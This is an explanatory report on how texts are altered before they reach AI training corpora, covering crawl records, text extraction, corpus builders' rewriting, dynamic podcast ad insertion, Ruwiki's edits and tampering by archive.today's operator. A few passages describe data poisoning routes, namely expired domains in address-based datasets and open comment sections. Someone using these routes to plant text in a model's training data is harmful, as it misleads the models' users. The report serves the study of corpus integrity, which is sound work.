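# Texts altered in redistribution and the integrity of AI training corpora

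## What happens to a text between its author and a training corpus?

A language model learns from a training corpus, a collection of text too large for anyone to read. The corpus for *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026), for instance, holds 20.7 trillion tokens (a token is a word or part of one) from web crawls, code, PDF documents and synthetic text. A crawler is a program that fetches and stores web pages. The best-known public crawl comes from Common Crawl, a nonprofit whose October 2026 release contains 2.16 billion pages.

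A crawler stores the text it finds at a web address, and that text is often a copy. A redistributor is anyone who passes a text on after its author has released it. Redistributors include hosts, archives, mirrors that reproduce another site, aggregators that gather texts from many publishers, and scraper sites that automatically copy their text from other sites. Some redistributors change the words, whether by accident, for profit or to deceive. An altered copy is one whose words differ from the version its author released.

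One such change, the meaningless phrase "vegetative electron microscopy", has reached AI models. ZME Science gives it two origins. Scanning software misread a 1950s journal page and joined "vegetative" in one column to "electron microscopy" in the next. Papers from 2017 and 2019 then used the phrase again, apparently through mistranslation from Farsi, in which the words for "vegetative" and "scanning" differ by a single dot. Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masr (2025) traced the phrase into AI systems in *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers*. According to Freethink's *AI thinks “vegetative electron microscopy” is real*, OpenAI's GPT-3 produces the phrase but older models do not, and the researchers concluded that it probably entered the training data through Common Crawl.

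### From the author to the crawler

The researchers' own article can illustrate the route. Until they released it, they could change any word, and only their drafts would show the change. A publisher's editors may then cut, retitle and later correct the text. The public record of their work is the byline, the date and any correction notice on the page. Retraction Watch (2025) mentions a journal article with a correction that changes "vegetative electron microscopy" to "scanning electron microscopy". A copy made before that correction still contains the nonsense phrase and usually doesn't indicate that a corrected version exists.

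Redistributors then republish the article. The website of ADM+S, an Australian research centre, carries it with its three authors' names and the date, 15 April 2025. Information for Practice, a news digest at New York University, carries *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers* under the same headline and credits The Conversation, but its text starts with a passage about OpenAI's secrecy, while the original starts with the discovery of the phrase. This is ordinary, open excerpting, but the resulting text differs from the one the authors released, and the web has no mechanism that makes redistributors note what they cut or added.

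Readers can also add text, either to the original page or to a copy. In 100 archive files from a late-2025 crawl, *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) counted 372,883 pages with a comment system. On 84,429 of them, about 23%, anyone could post without an account. The count covers text pages of every kind and measures where readers could add text, not how many copies differ from their originals.

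The crawler can truncate a page, though it does not reword the text. Common Crawl stored at most 1 MiB of a page before March 2025 and has stored up to 5 MiB since, according to an erratum attached to its *Web Archiving File Formats Explained* (2024). Common Crawl's indexes have flagged truncated pages only since a crawl in late 2019.

### What a crawl record contains

Common Crawl stores pages in the WARC (Web ARChive) format, which keeps the raw response from the website under a short header (Merity, 2014, *Navigating the WARC file format*). Common Crawl's *CDXJ Index* documentation shows a real header from October 2025, with the page's address, the time the crawler fetched it (to the second), the server's IP address, the length in bytes and a SHA-1 digest. The digest is a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint of a file that changes completely if any byte of the file changes.

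A digest shows only whether two files are identical. The same documentation lists two captures of Common Crawl's own "get started" page, made two days apart under two spellings of the address. Their digests differ, so at least one byte must have changed, but the index does not show whether the change was in a sentence or in invisible markup.

Common Crawl's *URL Index* is more detailed, with thirty columns for each page. Seventeen break down the web address. The others record the time and outcome of the fetch, the digest, the file type, the character encoding, the language, any truncation, and the page's location in the archive. No column records the author, the publication date, the licence, the version the author released, or any other site the text was copied from.

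Part of this may survive in the stored bytes. A WARC record keeps the page's whole HTML, the code from which a browser builds the page. That HTML will include a byline and a "canonical" link, which can name another address as the preferred version, if the redistributor left them in. Redistributors are least likely to do so in the cases where this information would help most.

### From stored page to training text

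Models train on plain text, so software must first extract the words from the HTML. Common Crawl publishes its own extracts, each with a reference to the fetch it came from. In *WARC to WET transformation (HTML to plain text)*, a thread on Common Crawl's mailing list, Sebastian concedes that this extraction "is not perfect" and names character encoding as one of the problems.

Many corpus builders prefer to run another extractor, and their choice affects what ends up in the corpus. In *Beyond a Single Extractor*, Li, Gardner and colleagues (2026) ran three common extractors over the same pages and applied the same filters to each result. Of the pages that survived filtering with at least one extractor, 61% survived with only one. All three extractors also had trouble with tables: jusText generally dropped them, resiliparse sometimes merged columns, and trafilatura sometimes lost the contents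 of cells.

*RESCRAPER* (Yu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) gives examples of how the extractor resiliparse can damage a page's text. In a table about a business jet, the year of first flight, the number built, the number in service and the size of the crew run together into one string of digits. From a page of the MySQL database manual, resiliparse dropped a list of things to do after installation, including a warning that the initial accounts have no passwords. It also does not reliably recover a page's publication date, one of the few clues to which of two versions came first, so *CORTEX* (2026) added a second extractor.

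Most documents are dropped after extraction. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, describes a pipeline that starts with 252.6 billion web documents. Filters for spam, length, repetition and language leave 38.8 billion, and removing duplicates and near-duplicates (documents that share most of their wording) leaves 9.7 billion. One deduplication step cuts long repeated passages from the remaining documents, 14% of the text by bytes, so the words inside a page can change here too. The builders also strip references to web addresses from academic PDFs, which removes any link back to a source.

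Source weighting then determines how often each text appears in training, without changing its wording. In the Olmo 3 mix, the builders raised educational code from 137 billion tokens to 409 billion and cut web pages from 8.14 trillion to 4.51 trillion.

A near-perfect record of training itself is now possible. In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) released a model whose every training step an outsider can replay on ordinary hardware and check bit for bit. An auditor can establish exactly which documents the model processed, and in what order. But the audit starts from the finished dataset, so if a mirror changed a sentence before the crawler fetched it, the audit will only confirm that the model was trained on the changed sentence.

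### The forms an alteration takes

- Insertion: a podcast host adds an advertisement to an episode, and its words end up in the transcript.
- Omission: an aggregator republishes the first half of a report and leaves out the half with the caveats.
- Substitution: a scraper site runs an article through a synonym program, and "material" becomes "fabric".
- Translation or paraphrase: a translator misreads one dot in Farsi, and "scanning" becomes "vegetative".
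- Conversion error: scanning software reads straight across two columns and makes a phrase that neither contained.
- Loss of attached signals: a copy of a paper circulates without the correction notice that the journal later attached to it.

A copy can keep every sentence of an article and still lose signals such as a "do not train" marker. Corrections, dates and licences appear on the page, but the marker is often elsewhere, in robots.txt, a file in which a site lists what crawlers may fetch. A copy on another site falls under that site's robots.txt, so the author's refusal is not copied with the text. Common Crawl keeps robots.txt files in a separate set of archive files from the page captures.

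### Revisions, drift and the corpus builder's own edits

Authors revise their texts, so two versions can differ even when no redistributor has altered either. The earlier paper with "vegetative electron microscopy" and the corrected one with "scanning electron microscopy" are both authentic. A program comparing them could not tell whether the paper had been corrected or tampered with unless it also had the correction notice.

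The content at a web address can also change over time, which is called content drift. This matters most for datasets that consist of addresses, which *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) contrasts with stored snapshots like those of Common Crawl and Wikipedia. LAION-5B, for example, is a list of five billion image addresses with captions. Anyone who downloads the images later gets what the addresses return that day, and by then a domain may have expired and been bought by someone else. The paper's measurements of expired domains concern images. A text corpus built from a stored crawl keeps each page as it was when fetched, although two monthly crawls can still contain different text for the same address.

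A corpus builder's own edits are harder to distinguish from altered copies because they now include rewriting. ReScraper, which Yu and colleagues released in September 2026, is a small language model (0.6 billion parameters) that extracts and cleans the text of web pages. It receives a page with every line numbered and lists the lines to drop, such as menus and footers. It then keeps the remaining text, edits it by deleting further lines or strings, deletes the page, or rewrites it. Keeping and editing leave the surviving words unchanged, while rewriting replaces the whole page with new prose.

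Yu and colleagues ran ReScraper over 18 million Common Crawl pages and got 7.44 billion tokens of unique text out of 17.69 billion. On a held-out sample, extraction alone removed 58% of the tokens. ReScraper changed fairly little beyond that step, leaving 56% of pages unchanged or with small deletions. Builders have a good reason to work this way, because a 2.8-billion-parameter model trained on the result scored 3.8% higher, in relative terms, than one trained on the output of the best competing pipeline.

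The model that taught ReScraper to edit was instructed to remove standard copyright footers but keep bylines. It was also told not to reword anything, yet some of the worked examples in its instructions do reword the text, as Yu and colleagues acknowledge. One of these, a news item about a street gathering, drops the statement that citizens fled the scene. The rewording had little effect on the training data. In the first training stage, only 0.43% of the target outputs changed or added any text.

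A fact could change unnoticed during rewriting. ReScraper learned from sample rewrites that only had to be non-empty, free of the rewriting model's stock phrases, and between 0.2 and 3 times the length of the source. Yu and colleagues compared ReScraper's own rewrites with their sources and found a mean similarity of 0.89 on BERTScore, an automatic measure of closeness in meaning where 1 is a perfect match. That score is high, but one wrong digit in a long page would barely lower it.

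Other builders rewrite text on a much larger scale. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) presents FinePhrase, a dataset of 486 billion tokens that a model produced by rephrasing web text. *From Data to Device* (2026) reports rewriting 83.93 billion tokens of poorly rated pages in the style of textbooks or blogs for a German model. The rewriting reduced them to 73.33 billion tokens, "likely omitting repetitive, colloquial, and non-educational content".

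Unlike a redistributor's changes, all of these leave the builder with both versions of the text, so anyone who doubts a rewrite can compare it with the stored page. ReScraper's released training sample also tags each page with the operation that produced its text.

### Why an altered copy is hard to notice

When a redistributor changes a text, there is usually no stored page of the original to go back to. The altered copy reads like any other text, and its crawl record is complete and correct, but the address, time and digest all describe the copy. To discover the change, someone would have to suspect that another version exists, find it, and work out which of the two the author wrote.

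Cleaning rules can even preserve traces of tampering. ReScraper's instructions tell the model to leave odd wording unchanged. In their example, "thorough new fabric on wind energy", the model must not change "fabric" to "material". The phrase looks like the output of a synonym program, a common tool for disguising copied text. The rule makes sense for jargon and for writers whose first language is not English, but it also lets disguised copies into the corpus unchanged.

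Data poisoning means placing text in a training corpus to change how the trained model behaves. An altered copy counts as poisoning only if someone made or spread it for that purpose. The phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" came from a scanning error, so it was not created for that purpose.

It is hard to establish from outside how often altered copies reach the leading commercial models. Snoswell and colleagues, in the passage that Information for Practice reproduces, complain that OpenAI and many other developers refuse to give precise details of their training data. There is little doubt that some of it comes from Common Crawl. PPC Land's *Common Crawl supplies paywalled content to AI companies despite publisher objections* relays an investigation by The Atlantic that names OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Nvidia, Meta and Amazon among the users, though Common Crawl has called several of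 the magazine's other claims false and misleading. These companies seldom publish what they do to the pages afterwards. JoyAI-LLM Flash and *K2-V2* (2025) do outline their processing steps, and Olmo 3 also comes with its data. Most of the evidence on altered copies therefore comes from open corpora, and it applies to closed models only so far as their pipelines resemble the open ones.

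## How does dynamic ad insertion change a text from one download to the next?

A podcast episode can change from one download to the next. Many podcast publishers now use dynamic ad insertion, in which the company that hosts the episode adds advertisements each time someone requests the file, rather than the publisher editing them in permanently. A transcript made from the file with speech recognition includes these advertisements, so transcripts of the same episode downloaded a month apart may contain different ones.

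Podcast ads used to be permanent. In AdExchanger's *Podcasts Try Dynamic Ad Insertion (But You Might Not Notice)* (about 2016), Matt Lieber of the podcast company Gimlet Media recalls that until recently an ad put into a show "stayed there. Forever." The industry now calls such ads "baked-in". They also add advertising to a transcript, but the ads are the same in every download.

### How the hosting company builds the file

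*How Dynamic Ad Insertion Actually Works* (Barletta, 2021) describes the process. The publisher uploads an episode and marks, to the millisecond, where advertisements may go. When a listener presses play or download, the hosting company learns the time, the episode, the listener's device and app, and the IP address, which gives a rough location. It then splices audio from matching advertising campaigns into the episode and sends the listener a complete mp3 made for that request. A transcript of that file therefore includes words supplied by whoever bought the advertising slot.

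An insertion can be as small as one name. Barletta's article is also the script of a demonstration episode, with alternative wordings for many of its lines. One line calls a hosting company "a great option" and a sponsor of Barletta's publication, and the company's name rotates among six options regardless of who is listening. The endorsement would name Podbean in one download and Castos in the next, in otherwise identical words.

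A crawler may not get the same advertisements as a human listener. Its requests often come from a data centre, and the software name it sends may not match any phone or smart speaker. Barletta's script has a separate line for devices that the hosting company cannot recognise.

### Two crawlers, one episode

Suppose a publisher stores a 30-minute interview with one ad slot at the start and another 12 minutes in. One crawler fetches it from Ohio in March, and another from Frankfurt in August.

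| | Ohio, March | Frankfurt, August |
|---|---|---|
| Slot at the start | supermarket ad, 30 seconds | trailer for another podcast, 15 seconds |
| Slot at 12:00 | mattress ad, 60 seconds; bank ad, 30 seconds | railway ad, 30 seconds |
| Length of the file | 32:00 | 30:45 |
| Sentence spoken at 5:00 in the interview | 5:30 | 5:15 |
| Sentence spoken at 20:00 in the interview | 22:00 | 20:45 |

At 150 words a minute, the interview accounts for the same 4,500 words in both transcripts. The Ohio transcript also contains about 300 words of advertising and the Frankfurt transcript about 110, and the ads may be entirely different. If the crawlers use different speech recognition software, their transcriptions of the interview will also differ in places.

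The gap between the two files' timestamps grows as the episode goes on. A sentence's time in each file is its time in the stored interview plus the length of everything inserted before it. The gap is 15 seconds at the earlier sentence and 75 seconds at the later one, so shifting every timestamp by the same amount won't align the files. Chapter times made for one file will mark the wrong places in the other.

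Plain text does not show where an advertisement starts or stops. *Detecting Extraneous Content in Podcasts* (Reddy, Yu and colleagues, 2021) reproduces a transcript in which a promotion for a podcast about dogs runs straight into the story of an 1871 Arctic expedition. Only the phrase "And now back to the story" marks the join.

The hosting company stores the interview with empty advertising slots, and a listener hears that version only if no advertisement fills them. Neither of the two downloaded files is therefore the original. But the publisher agreed to both, and the author released a recording with gaps for others to fill, so neither clearly fits the definition of an altered copy. A cryptographic hash can't show whether a file counts as altered, because each combination of advertisements produces a different hash.

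Dynamic ad insertion also makes a text's date unreliable. According to its product page, *Dynamic Ad podcast hosting platform*, the hosting company Transistor offers ad campaigns that cover past episodes as well as future ones. A transcript of a 2019 interview could therefore include an ad for a product launched in 2026.

### How common dynamic insertion is

*U.S. Podcast Advertising Revenue Study* (2022) found that dynamically inserted ads brought in 84% of US podcast advertising revenue in 2021, up from 67% in 2020 and 48% in 2019. Baked-in ads brought in the rest. These are the latest such figures from an industry body, and they come from a survey of podcast companies that the accounting firm PwC conducts for the Interactive Advertising Bureau (IAB), the American trade group for online advertising. The dynamically inserted share was about the same for ads read by the presenter and ads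 read by an announcer, so an inserted ad is often in the presenter's own voice.

IAB's next two editions, IAB (2023) and IAB (2024), do not update the 84% figure because their surveys did not ask how ads reached listeners. Podcast ad revenue has since roughly doubled, from $1.4 billion in 2021 to $2.9 billion in 2025, according to IAB's *Internet Ad Revenue Report* (2026). A return to baked-in ads seems unlikely, but the 84% figure is old, self-reported by companies, and weighted toward the highest-earning shows.

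The *Quarterly benchmark report* (2026) from Magellan AI, a podcast analytics firm, covers 102,059 episodes and puts the "ad load" at 8.86% in the third quarter of 2026. Ad load is the share of podcast time taken up by advertising, including promotions for other podcasts, according to Barrett Media's *Podcast advertising rises 28 percent* (2026), which reports the firm's first-quarter figure of 8.24%. At 8.86%, an hour-long episode would contain more than five minutes of advertising, counting both baked-in and dynamic ads.

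These figures all measure money or airtime. They do not show how many transcripts in training corpora contain inserted advertisements, or how many podcasts in those corpora carry any advertising.

### Show notes that change

An episode also comes with show notes, a written description that appears in podcast apps and often on a web page. Transistor sells "dynamic show notes", which add promotional text and links to the description of every episode of a podcast. When a campaign ends, the company removes the text.

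Promotions inserted into episode descriptions affect text corpora more directly than inserted audio does, because a crawler can collect the description without speech recognition. The crawler stores the same promotion under every episode if it visits during a campaign, and none if it visits afterward. The product page shows that the feature exists, but not how many podcasts use it.

Reddy and colleagues had annotators mark promotional material in 1,730 podcast episode descriptions, and found it in 62% of the descriptions and 44% of all sentences. They counted social media links and promotions of other podcasts as well as advertisements, and the creators probably wrote much of this themselves. But some of it looks more like a template, since two of their examples, one from a church and one about "deficient repertoires", contain the same sentence advertising Anchor, a podcasting platform.

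### Advertisements in transcript corpora

The best-studied collection of podcast transcripts is the Spotify Podcast Dataset, which was released in 2020 and contains 105,360 episodes. Google's speech recognition software produced the transcripts and got about 18% of the words wrong, according to *Modeling Language Usage and Listener Engagement in Podcasts* (Reddy, Yu and colleagues, 2021). Spotify has since withdrawn the dataset. Wolf (2025) writes in *Identifying Advertisements in Podcasts*, a master's thesis at the University of Hamburg, that it is unclear whether the dataset contained advertisements.

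The corpus did contain advertisements. In one transcript that Reddy and colleagues reproduce, a sandwich chain's advertisement interrupts an account of sabotage on a railway. In the engagement study, a program that sorted the words of the whole corpus into 100 topics produced one with words like "free", "app", "download" and "listen", which the researchers labelled "ad".

Reddy and colleagues used listening data to find advertisements without reading whole transcripts. For each second of an episode, Spotify knew what proportion of the people who had started it were still listening. This proportion dips where many people skip ahead, and the researchers guessed that these dips often marked advertisements. They estimated where each dip began and ended, extracted the transcript from 60 seconds before the dip to 90 seconds after it, and had annotators mark the extraneous passages.

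The annotators found nothing extraneous in 38.4% of the dips. Reddy and colleagues attribute most of these to introductions, which listeners also skip, and to dynamically inserted advertisements that listeners skipped but the transcribed file did not contain. This is good evidence that the version of an episode in a corpus can differ from the one listeners heard. The study does not give separate counts for the two causes, so the number of such episodes is unknown.

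The researchers then trained a classifier to label each sentence as extraneous or not. On transcripts, it found 87% of the extraneous sentences, but 31% of the sentences it flagged were ordinary content. It did much better on the written descriptions, with an F1 score of 0.94 against 0.77 for transcripts. F1 combines missed sentences and false flags into one score, where 1 is perfect.

They then used this classifier to label the text around 6,401 dips and trained a final version on those labels. The final version labelled 97% of test sentences correctly. This is somewhat less impressive than it sounds, because only about a quarter of the annotated sentences were extraneous, and a program that flagged nothing would have scored around 76%. The final version labelled every sentence correctly in two thirds of the test passages. The passages also came from places where listeners skipped, so the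 test provides little evidence of how well the classifier detects advertisements that people sit through.

### What advertisements do to a model

Reddy and colleagues also tested the effect of training a model on uncleaned text. They trained BART, a language model, to summarise about 82,000 episodes, using the transcripts as input and the creators' descriptions as target summaries. They then checked its summaries of 150 other episodes by hand.

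Extraneous material appeared in 73.2% of the summaries, compared with 50.0% of the creators' own descriptions. The summaries often advertised companies that had not sponsored the episode, and some contained made-up web addresses. When the researchers removed extraneous sentences from both transcripts and descriptions before training and testing, the share of summaries with extraneous material fell to 2.0%. The summaries from the model trained on cleaned data were also slightly closer to descriptions with the promotions removed.

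Cleaning works in this setting, but BART is small by current standards, and half the descriptions it learned to copy contained promotions. Podcast advertisements are a small part of the much more varied corpus used to train a large language model, so the 73.2% does not indicate how often such a model would produce them.

### How well software can remove them

Wolf needed a new dataset because no available one gave the times of advertisements in podcasts. The thesis calls collections of podcasts "non-deterministic" because their contents depend on when and where they are downloaded.

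Wolf downloaded up to five recent episodes of each of the top 100 shows in an American chart from October 2024, and annotated 160 episodes by hand. Advertisements filled 8.95% of the 171 hours, very close to Magellan's figure for 2026. Episodes most often had seven advertisements, usually grouped in blocks. About half were recordings supplied by the advertiser, and the presenter or the show's team read the rest.

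Wolf's best classifier used both sound and text and reached an F1 score of 0.80. Of the sentences it flagged, 94% were advertising, but it missed 31% of the advertising sentences. When its threshold is set to wrongly flag one sentence of content every half hour, it catches 61% of the advertising. At one wrong flag every two hours, it catches 39%. A corpus builder who used it would have to choose between losing some of the content and keeping much of the advertising.

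Sound was more useful than text for detecting advertisements. For advertisements supplied by the advertiser, a sound-only classifier scored 0.83 and a text-only classifier scored 0.73. For advertisements read by the presenter, the scores were 0.70 and 0.62. A corpus that keeps only transcripts therefore lacks the audio that would best help to identify and remove advertisements.

Advertising vocabulary still helps identify advertisements in longer passages. A simple word-counting program scored 0.91 on 185-word passages, and the strongest signs were brand names such as Shopify and BetterHelp. But Wolf had given the program the start and end of each advertisement, and finding those is the hard part of the task.

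Downloading an episode twice is another way to find the boundaries. Wolf describes a 2024 bachelor's thesis by Dahlin, who fetched each episode through two IP addresses and looked for the parts that differed. This method removes every advertisement if all of them are dynamic and chosen by location. That condition is demanding, because IAB found in 2021 that only about 26% of podcast advertising was sold by location, so two simultaneous downloads may well contain the same advertisement. Baked-in advertisements will always match. Downloads made months apart should differ more, but a corpus builder has to plan for that, and few would store the audio of a large corpus twice.

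Video versions avoid the problem of changing files. As of mid-2025, YouTube did not let creators change a video after uploading it, Wolf notes, and its rules banned embedded advertisements supplied by advertisers. Presenters could still read a sponsor's message, and such messages filled 3.4% of the 1,000 podcast-like videos in the thesis. A transcript of such a video would still contain advertising, but everyone who transcribed it would start from the same words. According to IAB, about 71% of American podcast creators now make video versions.

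### Advertisements on web pages

Most display advertisements on a web page load after the page itself. The server sends HTML containing a script, which the reader's browser runs to fetch an advertisement from another company. A crawler that stores only the HTML gets the script but not the advertisement. A podcast's hosting company, however, inserts the advertisement into the file before sending it, so any crawler that downloads the file gets the advertisement too.

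Sponsored articles and paragraphs that site owners add to old posts for a fee are closer to the podcast case, because their text is usually in the HTML. Text extraction is likely to keep both, since they look like any other article text, but it may drop a "sponsored" label that stands in a separate box. Reddy and colleagues point out that programs that strip advertisements from web pages rely heavily on clues in the page's code. Those clues are weak where paid text shares the layout of the article, and a podcast transcript has none.

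Redistributors can also rewrite links. A site that republishes a product review might replace each link to a shop with one that earns the site a commission. The visible words stay the same, and plain-text extraction usually discards link addresses, so this change rarely reaches a model, though it can if the corpus keeps links. Some sites rewrite links with a script that runs in the reader's browser, so the stored HTML still has the original links.

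### Subtitle credits and stamped PDFs

Subtitle files often contain lines that nobody speaks. Volunteers who subtitle a film may add their names at the beginning or end, and download sites may add a line promoting themselves. A corpus of film dialogue built from these files will include such lines unless someone filters them out.

The same lines may have affected speech recognition. Users of Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition model, have reported that it sometimes transcribes silence or music as a subtitle credit, such as one naming the volunteers of Amara.org, a subtitling site. Nothing in the audio suggests those words, and a model is unlikely to produce a real group's name by chance. Most plausibly, Whisper learned from recordings whose subtitles showed a credit while nobody was talking.

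These reports do not show how many such files Whisper's training data included, and OpenAI has not released that data. They also do not show that a redistributor added the credits, because a video's owner can publish subtitles that already contain a credit.

Other unspoken words in Whisper's output are much weaker evidence about its training. Wolf used one of the smaller Whisper models and found that it often got stuck and repeated the last sentence, sometimes in the middle of a conversation. Wolf classed a sentence as false if it appeared at least three times in a row. By that measure, 45% of the sentences in the audio podcasts were false, although they were short and took up less than a tenth of the time. The Amara credit is informative about the training data because it names something outside the recording, but a repeated sentence comes from the recording itself and gives no information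 about that data.

Academic PDFs can also change with each download. Some journal platforms, such as JSTOR, stamp the pages with the time of the download and the IP address or institution that requested it, so two copies of the same article have different hashes even though the author's words are the same. When software extracts the text, a stamp at the foot of a page can end up in the middle of a sentence that continues on the next page. Unlike an advertisement, the stamp is useful to corpus builders because it shows when the copy was made and which platform supplied it, and they lose that record if they delete the stamp.

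## How do mirrors, archives, aggregators and scrapers change what they copy?

Podcast hosts change files to make money, with the publishers' agreement. Most other redistributors don't ask the author before changing a text. Some change texts to comply with a national law or earn advertising revenue, and one did it to take revenge on a blogger. Others change texts unintentionally.

### Forks and mirrors

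Wikipedia's licence lets anyone fork the encyclopedia, which means copying all of it and editing the copy separately. In June 2023 Vladimir Medeyko, a former director of Wikimedia Russia, launched Ruwiki, a fork of Russian Wikipedia whose editors change articles to conform to Russian law. *Characterizing Knowledge Manipulation in a Russian Wikipedia Fork* (Trokhymovych, Kosovan and colleagues, 2025) compares the two encyclopedias article by article.

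Researchers took the titles of 1,925,452 Russian Wikipedia articles and looked up each one in Ruwiki. Every saved version of a wiki page has an ID and records the ID of the version before it. If this pair of IDs for Ruwiki's latest version appeared in Russian Wikipedia's history, the article was an exact copy of some Wikipedia version; otherwise, a Ruwiki editor had changed it.

For each changed article, the researchers found the last version the two sites shared and compared it with Ruwiki's latest version. This excluded any changes Wikipedia's volunteers made after that shared version. Software then listed the sentences Ruwiki's editors had inserted or deleted. It treated an inserted sentence and a deleted one as a single changed sentence when they were more than 60% similar, letter by letter.

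About 97.3% of the articles were exact copies, and 0.92% were missing from Ruwiki or closed to readers. Ruwiki's editors had changed the remaining 1.75%, or 33,664 articles. They had changed the text in about 18,500 of these (0.96% of all articles), and only elements such as formatting, references, tags and images in the others.

Ruwiki is therefore mostly a mirror. Its unchanged articles match some past version of Wikipedia, so they may be out of date. If Wikipedia's editors corrected an error the day after Ruwiki copied the page, Ruwiki may still have the error. This can happen to any mirror, even if its owner doesn't edit the text.

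The articles that Ruwiki changed were popular, drawing about 14.2% of Russian Wikipedia's page views. The subset whose text was changed drew about 9.6%. These figures don't measure Ruwiki's own traffic. The changed articles were also more contentious, since Wikipedia's editors had reverted edits to them almost twice as often as edits to the articles that Ruwiki left unchanged.

A corpus builder who spot-checked Ruwiki could easily miss the changes. A random sample of 100 articles has about a 38% chance of including no changed articles. A sample of articles about the war would make the changes look common, because Ruwiki's editors had changed 77.5% of the articles linked to both Ukraine and Russia.

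Many of Ruwiki's edits are only a few words long. In an article on a bay in the Dnipro delta, "Kherson region, Ukraine" became "Kherson region of Russia". The article on Vladimir Samokish still mentions sanctions by the European Union, the United States and Britain, but no longer gives Russia's invasion of Ukraine as the reason. The shortened sentence is true, so a fact-checker who saw only Ruwiki's version would find no error in it.

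The editors also changed references. They most often added websites of the Russian government and of the administrations in occupied territory, and the sources they most often removed included Ukrainian government sites. A reader who follows the references in an altered article may therefore find support for the altered wording.

To classify the changes, Trokhymovych and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4o mini summarise the edits to each of 30,599 articles in at most 40 words. A clustering program grouped similar summaries, and GPT-4o mini named the groups.

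| Kind of change | Share of edits |
|---|---|
| Territory reassigned from Ukraine to Russia | 24.19% |
| Updates to templates, references and geographical labels | 18.24% |
| Labels for places, cultural topics and age limits | 11.77% |
| Terms for the war, such as removing "invasion" | 11.24% |
| Removal of notices advising caution when editing | 10.37% |
| Descriptions of sanctions | 8.23% |
| Tags for Russian legislation on medicines | 5.32% |
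| LGBT rights and history | 0.48% |
| Other | 10.16% |

About 44% of the edits concern territory, terminology or sanctions. Many of the others are routine, such as a correction to a quiz show's broadcast times. These shares are approximate. GPT-4o mini at first rated 78.1% of the edits as fitting their groups, and 92% after it reassigned the misfits. The same model also wrote the summaries and named the groups, so the 92% mostly measures how consistent the model is with itself.

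The data end in September 2023, about three months after the launch, and leave out articles that Ruwiki's editors wrote from scratch. The editors have kept working since then, so the share of changed articles is probably higher now.

Medeyko announced in 2023 that Ruwiki's text would be used to train language models, according to Trokhymovych and colleagues. Yang and Roberts (2021), whom they cite, found that models trained on Baidu Baike, a state-regulated Chinese encyclopedia, linked political concepts to different adjectives than models trained on Chinese Wikipedia did. Different people wrote those two encyclopedias, but Ruwiki shares nearly all its text with Russian Wikipedia, so any effect on a model would probably be confined to a few subjects, above all the war.

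The comparison was possible because Ruwiki had kept Wikipedia's version numbers. A scraper site that copies an article usually keeps no such history.

### An archive that altered its own pages

People use web archives to see what a page contained on a certain day, so they have little reason to suspect that an archived copy has been altered. archive.today, an anonymously run service that saves pages on request, was one of the most widely used. English Wikipedia had more than 695,000 links to it, on about 400,000 pages, according to Heise's *Hundreds of thousands of links*.

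In 2023 the blogger Jani Patokallio published an investigation into who runs archive.today. In January 2026 the operator added code to the site's CAPTCHA page that made visitors' browsers flood Patokallio's blog with requests. On 7 February Wikipedia's editors opened a formal discussion about whether to stop linking to the service. Many hesitated because archive.today held the only surviving copies of some sources.

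Mitchsavl's *English Wikipedia deprecates archive.today after DDoS against blog, altered content* reports that on 18 February editors produced evidence that the operator had also altered stored pages. In one example, a 2021 capture of a 2012 blog post, the operator had replaced "Nora" with "Jani Patokallio" in the line "Comment as: Nora".

Tom's Hardware reported that the change made it look as if Patokallio had written comments on the post. But *The Disintegration Loops* (Nelson, 2026) reproduces the line, and it looks like part of the comment form, which shows the name of the account in use. If so, the alteration falsely linked Patokallio to the page but did not attribute invented words to the blogger.

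The operator soon changed the name back, so the evidence survived only because editors had saved the altered page elsewhere. One copy, dated 19 February, is in Megalodon, a Japanese web archive. Another editor saved a page of Google search results in a third archive, Ghostarchive, as evidence that the operator had reversed the change. Nelson, who researches web archives, found the Megalodon copy too small to read but located Patokallio's name in the page's code.

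Nelson calls this the first known case of a major web archive altering its contents deliberately and maliciously. It is unclear how many pages the operator altered. Patokallio's account, Gyrovague's *archive.yesterday*, mentions "a series of archived articles" unrelated to the blogger. In March, an editor commenting on Mitchsavl's article objected that only one incident was known and that the discussion had closed about seven hours after the report of tampering. Others replied that an operator who had altered pages once could do it again, perhaps automatically and across much of the archive.

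English Wikipedia's editors decided on 20 February to ban new links to archive.today and to remove or replace existing ones. Around 11 June, according to Gyrovague, archive.today began sending readers who clicked through from Wikipedia to the Tehran Times instead of the stored page. The same address therefore returned different text depending on where the reader came from. Four days later, a ban took effect on all Wikimedia projects.

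A crawler that fetched the 2012 post from archive.today while the false name was there would have stored that name, and one that fetched it after the reversal would have stored "Nora".

No replacement had appeared by late August 2026, according to Legoktm's *Proposal for a dedicated archive site for Wikipedia* (2026). Legoktm suggests an archive in which editors capture pages in their own browsers and upload them under their Wikipedia accounts. An editor could still falsify a page before uploading it, but other editors could trace the falsification to an account and check all the account's other uploads.

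### Manipulation by the owner of the page

A website's owner may also want to control what an archive shows. For example, a publisher might want to hide a silent edit, or a government might want to hide a statement it has withdrawn. *The Power to Never Be Wrong* (Kirchner, Tsoukaladelis and colleagues, 2025) examined eight archives, including archive.today and the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine. The researchers had each archive save at least 195 pages they had built, which showed how its crawler behaved, and then tested whether a page's owner could manipulate the stored copy.

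All eight archives rewrite the pages they store, mainly so that images and other parts of a page load from the archive instead of the live web. All eight were also open to at least one kind of manipulation. A page's owner could show the archive something different from what ordinary visitors saw. On seven of the archives, the owner could also change how the page looked after the archive had stored it.

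The exception was archive.today, which removes the working code from the pages it saves. It offered the best protection against changes by a page's owner but none against changes by its own operator.

Kirchner and colleagues tested only their own pages, so the study shows what page owners could do, not how often they do it. It also has limited bearing on the text in crawls, because the later changes depend on code that runs in a reader's browser, and a crawler that stores a page without running its code would probably miss them. The danger is greater for someone who looks up an archived page to find out what an author originally wrote. Seven of the eight archives responded to the researchers, and one, Perma.cc, has released fixes.

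### Copies of copies

Archives can also lose content by accident. Nelson saved a 2018 tweet in the Wayback Machine, then saved that copy in archive.today, the archive.today copy in Perma.cc, and the Perma.cc copy back in the Wayback Machine. Each step lost some information, and Nelson describes the last copy as "a mere shadow of the original".

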